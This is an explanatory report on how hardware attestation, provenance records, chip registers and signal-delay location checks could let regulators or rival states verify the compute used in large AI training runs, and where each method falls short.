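# Hardware attestation and model provenance for tracking large AI training runs, and their limits

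## Large training runs and what it takes to track them

Hardware attestation and model provenance are two kinds of technical evidence about how an AI developer has used its chips. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware and settings, and others can check the signature remotely. Provenance is a model's history. Evidence for it comes from records the developer keeps during training, or from statistical tests on the finished model that indicate whether it descends from another one. Governments and rival developers could use such evidence to learn who is training very large models, on how many chips and for how long, without relying on the developer's word. The operator is the party that runs the chips and whose claims need checking. The verifier is the party that checks those claims, and may be a regulator, a treaty body or another state.

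Most of this exists only as proposals and small experiments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that chip designers including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of the underlying security features. But these features are commonly used to hide a cloud customer's work from the cloud provider, which is a different task from showing a regulator how large a training run was.

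### What a training run is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. The software feeds in a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and compares the model's predictions with the text that actually follows. It then calculates the small change to each weight that would reduce the error, and applies those changes. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times.

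Large models have to be trained on many chips at once because a single chip has too little memory and would need centuries to finish. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes, while a leading data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 holds 80, so developers split the weights across chips. Because all the chips are working on one model, they have to exchange results at every step, which requires much faster links than ordinary computing does. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large-scale training as hundreds or thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. A project of that size leaves a physical and logistical footprint, and usually only a sizeable organisation can carry it out. The footprint makes tracking conceivable, but it does not reveal the purpose of the training. Shavit points out that training a model for social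 benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

Three other activities use the same chips and are easy to confuse with a training run.

Inference is the use of a finished model. A user sends a question and the model produces an answer token by token, with its weights unchanged. A company may devote as many chips to inference as to training, but it can divide inference among small groups of chips that exchange no data with one another. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear, because training by reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference. The model generates many answers, and a scoring program rewards the good ones.

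Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions or specialise in law.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student gains part of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher needed, and a count of the computation used to train the student leaves out what was used to train the teacher. This omission matters a lot when a law sets a limit on computation.

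### From parameters to chips

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from simple counting. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working backwards from the error to the corrections costs about twice as much, which adds four. Some models use only a portion of their parameters for any given token, and N then stands for the active ones.

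Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule closely matches known runs. Chinchilla, the DeepMind model in Shavit's title, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for it, compared with the 5.76 × 10²³ that Shavit lists. The formula omits all compute used outside the main run, such as for failed attempts, preliminary experiments and generating the text used in the model's own reinforcement learning.

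The number of chips needed for a training run depends on each chip's speed, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, using 16-bit numbers. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable working assumption for a large run. At that rate, one chip performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes roughly 290,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. That is 29 days on 10,000 chips, or almost 800 years on one. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145 days on 100,000 chips. By contrast, fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 17 chip-days, or a little over two days on a single eight-chip server.

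The utilisation figure deserves some suspicion because the 29-day estimate depends heavily on it. If the operator could keep every chip at its peak, the run would take 12 days. A verifier who knows only how many chips ran and for how long can therefore calculate the maximum compute used, but not the actual amount. Even that maximum depends on the number format, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. Shavit cautiously assumes full use of every chip in his own estimates.

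The same arithmetic shows why tracking can only cover the largest training runs. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and by Shavit's figures ten fully used H100s could repeat the run in a year, which is too few chips for anyone to find. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only "large-scale" use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and they suggest that a practical threshold might be far higher, at hundreds of thousands of chips. Because chips keep getting faster and training methods more efficient, the resources needed to reach a given level of ability eventually fall below any fixed threshold.

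### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and it requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). On the assumptions above, this threshold corresponds to the run of 10,000 H100s for 29 days, which is not large by 2026 standards.

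In the United States, the states now set the thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also defines the models it covers by their training compute, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's frontier-AI law adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, a list that does not include measuring a developer's compute.

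President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, if the network linking them was fast enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress in early December 2026, none of them yet law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal testing centre set bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input to limit, but a limit would be worth little if nobody could measure how much compute developers use.

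At present, nobody outside the company measures training compute. Ansari compared the EU, the US and the UK (which relies on voluntary agreements with developers) and found that all three depend on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was accurate or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. A developer can benefit from this without lying outright. If its model lands near 10²⁵ FLOP, it has a strong incentive to count narrowly, for example by leaving out a distillation teacher or treating a restarted run as two runs.

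### Who wants to know

Domestic regulators are the most obvious users of better evidence. They can already demand records and punish false ones, as tax and financial authorities do, so they would use technical evidence mainly to confirm figures companies have reported.

Export-control agencies have a harder problem, because the chips that concern them are in other countries. A data centre in South-East Asia can lawfully buy American chips and then rent them over the internet to a company in China that could not have bought them itself. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows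 its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". Chips already installed can come under the rule if the data centre's customers change. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for such companies.

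The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 therefore scores about 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch made the same conversion, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relayed. At 40 per cent utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the American rule applies at a much smaller scale than the European one. However, it relies on paperwork. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Hardware checks are only beginning to supplement this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Nvidia's announcement that some overseas cloud providers will have to verify the location of its chips.

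The most demanding users of tracking would be states considering an agreement to limit or slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories, among them Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. They do not specify the tools, but a state that slows down because a rival has promised to do the same will want a way to check that the rival has kept its promise.

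People can want the technology without sharing the signatories' outlook. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the statement by saying they were unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They still recommended faster work on verification, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements if they ever needed to.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, would go further and have companies start now to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and have outside auditors verify the reports. His main argument is that almost any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. This seems right, and it widens the task, because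 a verifier who watches for one enormous training run could miss a large research programme made up of thousands of small ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

When one state tracks another's training runs, the operator has more ways to resist than it would under domestic oversight. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. A government in that position has skilled hackers and unlimited physical access to its own chips, and it can order several companies to contribute a few chips each to a shared run. It also has legitimate secrets to protect, because a full account of a training run would include the model's weights, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets.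 A workable check therefore has to let the verifier reach a verdict without obtaining them.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues offer the clearest breakdown of the problem in a RAND working paper that draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review. In their scheme, operators first declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and the verifier checks that these declarations are correct and complete. A training run is declared if the operator has reported it to the verifier, and undeclared otherwise. This scheme raises three questions of fact.

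Are the declared runs described truthfully? An operator might report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that in fact went well past 10²⁵, or name the wrong training data. (Baker and colleagues treat it as a separate matter whether an honestly described run obeys the rules, since the answer depends on what the rules are.)

Tracking large training runs requires accounting for all use of the known data centres. If an operator has 100,000 H100s and truthfully declares a run on 60,000 of them, the other 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week.

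And are there chips or sites that the verifier does not know about at all?

The table shows how far each kind of evidence could go towards an answer, assuming the proposals work as intended. "Investigation" includes inspections, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

| Question | Attestation | Provenance records | Provenance tests | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are declared runs described truthfully? | Partly: which chips ran which software | Yes, their main use | Partly: can expose a hidden parent model | Partly: staff may contradict the report |
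| Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | Partly, if every chip keeps a log | Only by adding up the declared work | No | Partly: inspections and insiders |
| Are there hidden chips or sites? | Hardly, unless chips need a licence to keep working | No | No, though an unexplained model may raise suspicion | Yes, the main source |

The case in the bottom row is a problem because an operator with a secret data centre supplies no signatures or training records from it, which leaves the more technical kinds of evidence almost useless. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator intent on cheating will do so in whichever way the verifier is least likely to detect, so the overall chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching that one. If a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden sites, its overall chance is roughly 20 per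 cent, unless a hidden site costs so much to build that the operator would rather risk a false declaration. They also allow for an operator who stays just under the limit in several places at once, with some spare chips in a declared data centre and a modest hidden site elsewhere. Their remedy is to set the threshold for each separate check lower than the one in the agreement, for example at half.

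## How a chip proves its identity and its software

A verifier checking a declared run wants at least a few facts that do not come from the operator, and attestation can supply some from inside the chip. The verifier compares the chip's signed claims with a policy. According to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an introduction from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, the verifier must also be able to grant or withhold something based on the result, because attestations that are logged but never read do not improve security. A cloud customer can refuse to send its data to a machine that fails. A regulator would need an equivalent, such as the power to order an inspection.

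### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different number. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.

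Nvidia has sold AI chips capable of attestation since the H100, but it publishes few details of how the attestation works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the system from patents, Nvidia's open-source drivers, and messages they intercepted between the software and an H100. At the factory, Nvidia burns a different secret identity key into fuses on each chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia also issues a certificate for the matching public key. That certificate can be verified using a higher one, and so on up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. Anyone with a genuine copy of the root can follow the chain down to a single chip.

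When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program in permanent memory. Each stage of the start-up checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware (the chip's built-in software) before running it. The chip also hashes the firmware as it loads, a step known as measurement. Many security chips keep one running value M for the whole start-up and update it with every new component c:

M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(c))

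Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing two values end to end. Nobody can remove a component from the history later, because each value depends on all those before it. The H100 also combines its fused secret with the firmware measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, adding one link to the certificate chain.

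The verifier now sends a challenge containing a new random number, called a nonce. The reply has to include that number, so the operator cannot reuse an old report from before the chip's firmware or settings changed. An H100's report has room for 64 measurements, each the hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, and also lists the driver and firmware versions. The chip signs all of this with its attestation key.

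To judge the report, the verifier looks up those versions in a service run by Nvidia and downloads a signed list of the hashes they should produce. It accepts the report if four conditions hold:

1. The certificates lead to the genuine root, and Nvidia has revoked none of them.
2. The signature matches the report.
3. The nonce is the one the verifier sent.
4. Every measurement is among the permitted values.

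A chip can fail a check even when nobody has cheated. The Trusted Computing Group warns that faulty attestation could wrongly condemn hardware worth millions of dollars, and that large AI machines need almost every component working. If one report in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, daily checks on 10,000 chips would raise ten false alarms a day, and inspectors would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

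### Joining the processor's report to the GPU's

A GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of AI chip Nvidia makes) takes its instructions from an ordinary processor in the same server, and a report from the GPU alone does not cover the software giving those instructions. Nvidia's system therefore works only alongside a processor that offers confidential computing, which Intel and AMD both sell. Such a processor runs work in a hardware-protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the server cannot access.

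The processor produces its own report. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, examines one from a Google Cloud server that combined Intel processors with H100s. The report contains a hash of the Intel module that manages protected machines, a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, four registers for later stages of start-up, and 64 bytes that can hold the verifier's nonce. CENSUS also tested whether an outsider could work out the right hashes in advance. Starting from a public version of the Ubuntu operating system, its engineers predicted one of the registers exactly. They could also reproduce the hash of the initial firmware and so confirm that Google had loaded the expected version, but they could not check everything the firmware does because part of its source code is not public.

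The operator can send both reports to the verifier, or a program inside the virtual machine can check the GPU first and add the result to the processor's report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services and uses the second method. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area.) A remote verifier can trust the GPU check because the processor has measured the program that performs it.

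The virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. On an H100, the main data transfers alone use 32 keys, with separate ones for each copying unit, direction and level of software privilege. The protected virtual machine encrypts outgoing data before placing it in a shared buffer, and the GPU decrypts the data only after copying it into its own protected memory.

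Gu and colleagues found that the encryption covered most commands and data but left some coordination signals and timing visible to the host server. They concluded that the server's owner could sometimes infer what the chip was doing and might in some cases interfere with it. They could not assess the part of Nvidia's software that launches most AI work, because its source code is closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

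A large training run also needs protected links between its GPUs. The H100 does not encrypt those links, even in the mode that lets several GPUs share one protected machine. Nvidia added link encryption in the next generation, Blackwell, which makes it better suited to protecting a training run. But Blackwell is newer and has had less scrutiny, and most of outsiders' detailed knowledge of the design comes from tests on a single H100.

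### The performance cost

Operators will resist a check that slows their chips substantially. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing on one server with two Intel processors and eight Blackwell B200 chips. They ran each task twice, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the slowdown looks small, but the paired design is sound and they report the bad results along with the good.

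| Task | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference, one GPU, modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Inference, four or eight GPUs, well-configured software | About 1.5–3% |
| Inference, one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The range for inference is wide partly because the processor sends each piece of work to the GPU over an encrypted channel, which raised the delay per piece from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. The encrypted mode also makes the processor wait for results that it would otherwise collect in the background. Software that sends work in large batches and collects results on a separate thread avoids nearly all of the loss.

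The slowdown in training is harder to fix because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. In the paper's tests, encryption cut the raw speed of those links by 11 to 18 per cent. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. The paper's summary puts the training slowdown at 10 to 13 per cent, but that range leaves out the 8-bit result, even though 8-bit training appeals to developers because it saves compute.

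If the 13 per cent figure held at scale, the 29-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s from the previous section would take about 33 days. It may well not hold, because Asad and Grunseid used a single server, whereas a run that size needs more than a thousand. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with the network, so traffic between servers has to go through the processors and the slow encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect, and they left out the time that attestation takes. For the runs that governments care about, 13 per cent is best read as a lower bound, and the true figure is unknown.

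### What a report leaves out

Even a perfect report describes a chip's condition, which is a much narrower matter than what the operator did with it.

| Question | Does a valid report answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip? | Yes, if the keys are still secret |
| Which firmware version is it running? | Yes |
| Is the confidential mode on? | Yes |
| What software did the protected machine start with? | Yes, from the processor's report |
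| What ran after that? | Only as far as the measured software limits it |
| How many operations did the chip perform? | No |
| What was the work for? | No |
| Did other chips take part? | No, each chip reports only on itself |

The fourth row is less informative than it looks. A standard training program that reads its settings from a file after start-up has the same hash whether it trains a model of one billion parameters or 100 billion. Designers can include the settings in the measurement, as Tinfoil does with its configuration file, but they have to think of every setting that matters. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses. She thinks this is perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail, because it doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

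A hash is also of little use until someone has examined the software it identifies. The verifier needs either the source code and a way to rebuild exactly the same program from it, or an auditor it trusts to examine the code and rebuild the program. AI companies treat their training code as a trade secret, so the verifier will probably have to rely on an auditor.

Gloria Z also points out that an attestation report covers only one virtual machine, so the same server may be running a second one without the verifier knowing. She calculates that if 1 per cent of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU data centre went unreported, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days. That is the stricter threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Her figure assumes the chips run at peak speed. At 40 per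 cent utilisation, the same 100 chips would take about 290 days to reach that threshold and nearly eight years to reach the European one of 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether a small leak matters depends heavily on where the limit is set.

Asking for reports at random times helps a little, because each report shows that the chip was in an approved state at that moment. To count the work done between reports, a verifier needs further evidence, such as weight snapshots (copies or hashes of the model weights in a chip's memory). The confidential mode can make counting harder, because it turns off detailed timing and profiling tools, and some of their readings would be useful to a verifier. Nvidia disables these tools because they could leak a customer's secrets.

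### Following a program while it runs

Control-flow attestation tries to establish what ran after start-up. A program consists of short blocks of instructions, and its code determines which block may follow which. A verifier can list the permitted transitions in advance. While the program runs, a monitor records the blocks it executes, and the verifier checks that the recorded path contains only permitted transitions.

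Researchers have done this for ordinary processors for years. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Nvidia, presents what it describes as the first version to cover a processor and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so recording each one separately would produce far too much data. The threads advance in groups of 32, called warps, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp. It also records which GPU program the processor launched, from which point in the processor's code, and with how many threads. This guards against someone substituting one legitimate program for another.

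The team built a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices. The prototype detected a known method of hijacking a GPU program, which the team reproduced for the test. Recording every block made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower across eight models. Recording only the start of each function made it 1.9 to 6.9 times slower. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that the team used to insert the monitoring. On ordinary processors, dedicated tracing hardware can keep the slowdown below 5 per cent, but Nvidia's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

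Nobody has tried this on a training run, so these estimates are rough. The 29-day run would take 55 days at 1.9 times the normal duration, and well over a year at 15.5 times. No developer would accept either slowdown for a whole run, but tracing a few randomly chosen minutes might be practical.

A second limitation is that Lindenmeier and colleagues designed WarpGuard to protect a robot from an outsider who exploits a bug in its software. They assume that the operating system, drivers and monitor are trustworthy, but a data centre operator controls all of these unless something else locks them down. The prototype is also unfinished, because it collects the processor's trace without checking it and a person has to compare the launches with the policy by hand. A full trace could in principle let a verifier count training steps, which a launch-time report cannot, but it would not reveal the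 purpose of the work because the permitted path through a training program is much the same for any dataset.

### When the operator owns the machine

Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that rents out the server. The customer chooses the software, knows what it should be and wants to keep it private. The cloud company could lose business if caught tampering, and it uses locked cages and cameras to keep its own staff away from the machines.

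When attestation is used for tracking, an AI company that trains on its own chips is both customer and server owner, and the verifier is an outsider. The company under suspicion chooses the software whose hash appears in the report, and it owns the cages and cameras. If the operator is a state, it can also compel others to help. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that when a state forces a cloud provider to install compromised software, a hash that outsiders cannot interpret gives no meaningful assurance.

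Since 2025, academic teams have shown that people with physical access to a server can undermine the keys that attestation depends on. Chipmakers reply that they never promised to prevent such attacks. Intel (2025) said that new work from Georgia Tech and Purdue University did not change its earlier statement that these physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and planned no fix, and that there was no sign of anyone using the method outside the laboratory. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip package.

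The vendors' position is reasonable for the market they serve, but for a verifier it means that the guarantee does not cover what a determined operator would try first. A false report signed with a genuine key passes all four checks above, so the verifier cannot tell from the report that it is false.

How much this matters depends on who the operator is. A company under domestic law would need several employees to help with the tampering, and any of them could report it. The company would also risk prosecution to hide something that an inspector might find anyway. Attestation from such a company seems fairly good evidence. A government with its own laboratories and no fear of prosecution could tamper far more easily, so its rivals should not rely on attestation alone.

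### Who holds the root keys

The checks described so far assume that the manufacturer is honest. Nvidia makes the chip, certifies its identity, decides which certificates to revoke and publishes the list of correct measurements. A verifier who relies on Nvidia for all four has to trust it at each stage. Anyone who controls a root key could certify a chip that does not exist and produce reports for it that look genuine.

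CENSUS traced the equivalent keys at Intel. Each processor leaves the factory with two secrets fused into it. Intel keeps a copy of one in a secure vault and says it keeps no copy of the other. Intel also holds the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could certify a replacement attestation key. For this reason, CENSUS advises customers to check the individual measurements themselves rather than rely on a verdict from Intel's online service. This protects against carelessness in the service, but not against deliberate deception by Intel.

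This worry is remote for most cloud customers but central when states check each other, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. The United States could reasonably trust Nvidia's signature on a report from a data centre in Asia, but China would have little reason to trust the same signature on a report from Texas. The reverse would be true for Huawei's chips. Gloria Z thinks a treaty that relied only on manufacturers based in one country would probably be unacceptable, and she regards the vendors' control of the keys as the hardest part of the system to accept.

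To limit any single party's control, several parties could each add a key, so that a false report would need all of them to collude. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny random variations in its silicon. In principle, the manufacturer then has no list of secrets to protect, although somebody still has to record which key belongs to which chip.

Open designs address a different worry, that the chip contains a hidden weakness. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the complete design of the small security component that holds the keys and performs the measurements. Rival governments could study the same design and check that it is sound. Gloria Z reports that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But a published design does not prove that the factory followed it, and she acknowledges that manufacturing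 remains opaque.

Somebody would therefore have to examine actual chips. Inspectors could take a random sample and compare it with the published design, or look for signs that the operator had altered it. If a fraction f of the chips is bad and inspectors examine n of them, the probability of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have been altered, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 100 have been altered, inspectors would need a sample of almost 3,000 for the same chance. But 100 altered chips are less worrying, because they would need nearly eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while 1,000 would need 290 days. A few hundred inspections could therefore catch tampering large enough to matter, provided that inspectors can recognise an altered chip.

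That condition is hard to meet. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU package to probe its insides is likely to ruin the chip, so a thorough examination may destroy every chip in the sample. A less thorough one could miss an operator who had obtained a key without leaving a mark. Tamper-evident packaging, such as a seal or coating that nobody can open and restore unnoticed, would help inspectors by showing whether someone had interfered with a chip or server since the last visit. Nuclear inspectors use seals in a similar way, but on containers and equipment that can stay shut for long periods. Data centre technicians frequently open servers to replace failed parts. Each repair would break a seal, so an inspector would have to attend or the operator would have to film the work to show that the break was innocent. The sample also has to come from a complete list of the operator's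 chips.

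## Checking where chips are

A verifier can ask a chip for a signed report only if it knows the chip exists, so any count of training compute has to start with a count of chips. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 H100s and accounts for all their work, but owns 110,000. The extra 10,000 are enough for the 29-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and even a perfect check of the declared chips would not reveal it.

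### A register of chips

A chip register would work much like a vehicle register. Each entry would list a chip's serial number, its owner and the site where it runs. The seller and buyer would both report every transfer, and a mismatch between their reports would prompt an inquiry. Owners would also have to report scrapped chips, and perhaps hand over the remains.

Some policy proposals include parts of this idea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the US Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notice whenever a controlled AI chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. That would help with export controls, but not with a foreign government's efforts to learn about chips in Texas, because those never leave the country.

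A register that relies on labels and paperwork is easy to corrupt. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company legally imports chips into a third country, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

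Attested identity makes the register harder to cheat. If each entry also holds the public key that matches the chip's fused identity key, an operator cannot present one chip as two or substitute a cheaper card for a missing H100. The verifier can compare the chips' replies with the register and list the chips that did not respond.

Signatures cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered, so registration has to begin at the factory. This is easier because the industry is concentrated. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. But CSIS also reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If this is true, a register based on TSMC's sales records would have included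 those chips but listed the wrong owner for all of them. It would also have missed any chips made in China's own factories.

Chips already in use are a further problem. Their owners would have to declare them, and inspectors would have to count by hand any that are too old to sign a report.

### Timing a reply

The register records where a chip should be. To check where it is, the verifier can time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock, which it stops when the chip's signed reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so the time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

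d ≤ v(t − p) / 2

Here d is the distance, v the speed of the signal, t the round-trip time and p the shortest time in which the chip could have produced its signature. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the signing time is negligible, the signal took 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is within 1,000 km. A cautious verifier might use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because radio links are faster than fibre. The limit is then 1,500 km.

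The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables follow coastlines and railways, and routers hold messages in queues. The operator can also add a delay on purpose. These delays can only make the chip look farther away, since making it look nearer would require a signal faster than light. This is true even if a state controls every cable in its territory. The signature is still essential, because without it any computer near the landmark could answer on the chip's behalf.

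A fast reply proves that a chip is close, but a slow one proves very little, since a nearby chip can also be slow to answer. Many data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor are within about 50 km of Singapore, whereas Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km away. A chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre, so any quicker reply rules Hainan out. Hanoi is a much harder case because it is about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to prove that the chip was in Vietnam. Each millisecond of unexplained delay, whether in the network or in the signing, adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance.

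Honest operators will sometimes fail the test because of network congestion. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that congestion varies, so a fixed allowance for it causes false alarms. Repeating the test is a simple remedy, because one fast reply is enough to pass. A chip in Johor that replies slowly at noon may reply quickly at three in the morning.

Using several landmarks narrows the area, because each one limits the chip to a circle on the map and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 10 milliseconds and one in Bangkok in 8, it is within 1,000 km of the first and 800 km of the second. The two cities are about 1,430 km apart, so the overlap is a lens about 370 km wide and 1,100 km long, covering southern Thailand, nearby sea and the tip of Vietnam. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for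 American Innovation, describes systems with a dozen or more landmarks. Adding landmarks also raises the chance that at least one route is free of congestion.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than a delay check, but Transformer notes that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* argues that delay checks are hard to falsify and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

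That last judgement does not apply to tracking training runs. An export-control agency mostly wants to know which country a chip is in. A verifier who has to account for all the work at a declared data centre needs to know that the chips are in that building rather than one 30 km away, a difference of 0.3 milliseconds in signal delay. The landmark would have to be inside the data centre or next door, on land that the operator or its government controls, and someone would have to make sure that nobody moved or tampered with it.

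The method also fails if the operator has extracted a chip's private key, because another machine in the right place could then sign the replies. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by measurable quirks of its hardware, with no stored key. In their small-scale tests, the method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy. This is promising, but a register would hold millions of chips, so an error rate of one in a thousand would misidentify thousands of them.

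### What timing costs compared with a visit

The simplest alternative is to send an inspector, who can count chips even when they are switched off and does not depend on a key staying secret. But visits are expensive, and chips can be moved between them. Video tours are cheaper, though IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that operators could stage them or generate the video with AI.

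Delay checks look cheap by comparison. Transformer reports IAPS estimates that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If the system covers a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, while an H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. A demonstration on H100s ran its landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service, so even the new servers may be unnecessary.

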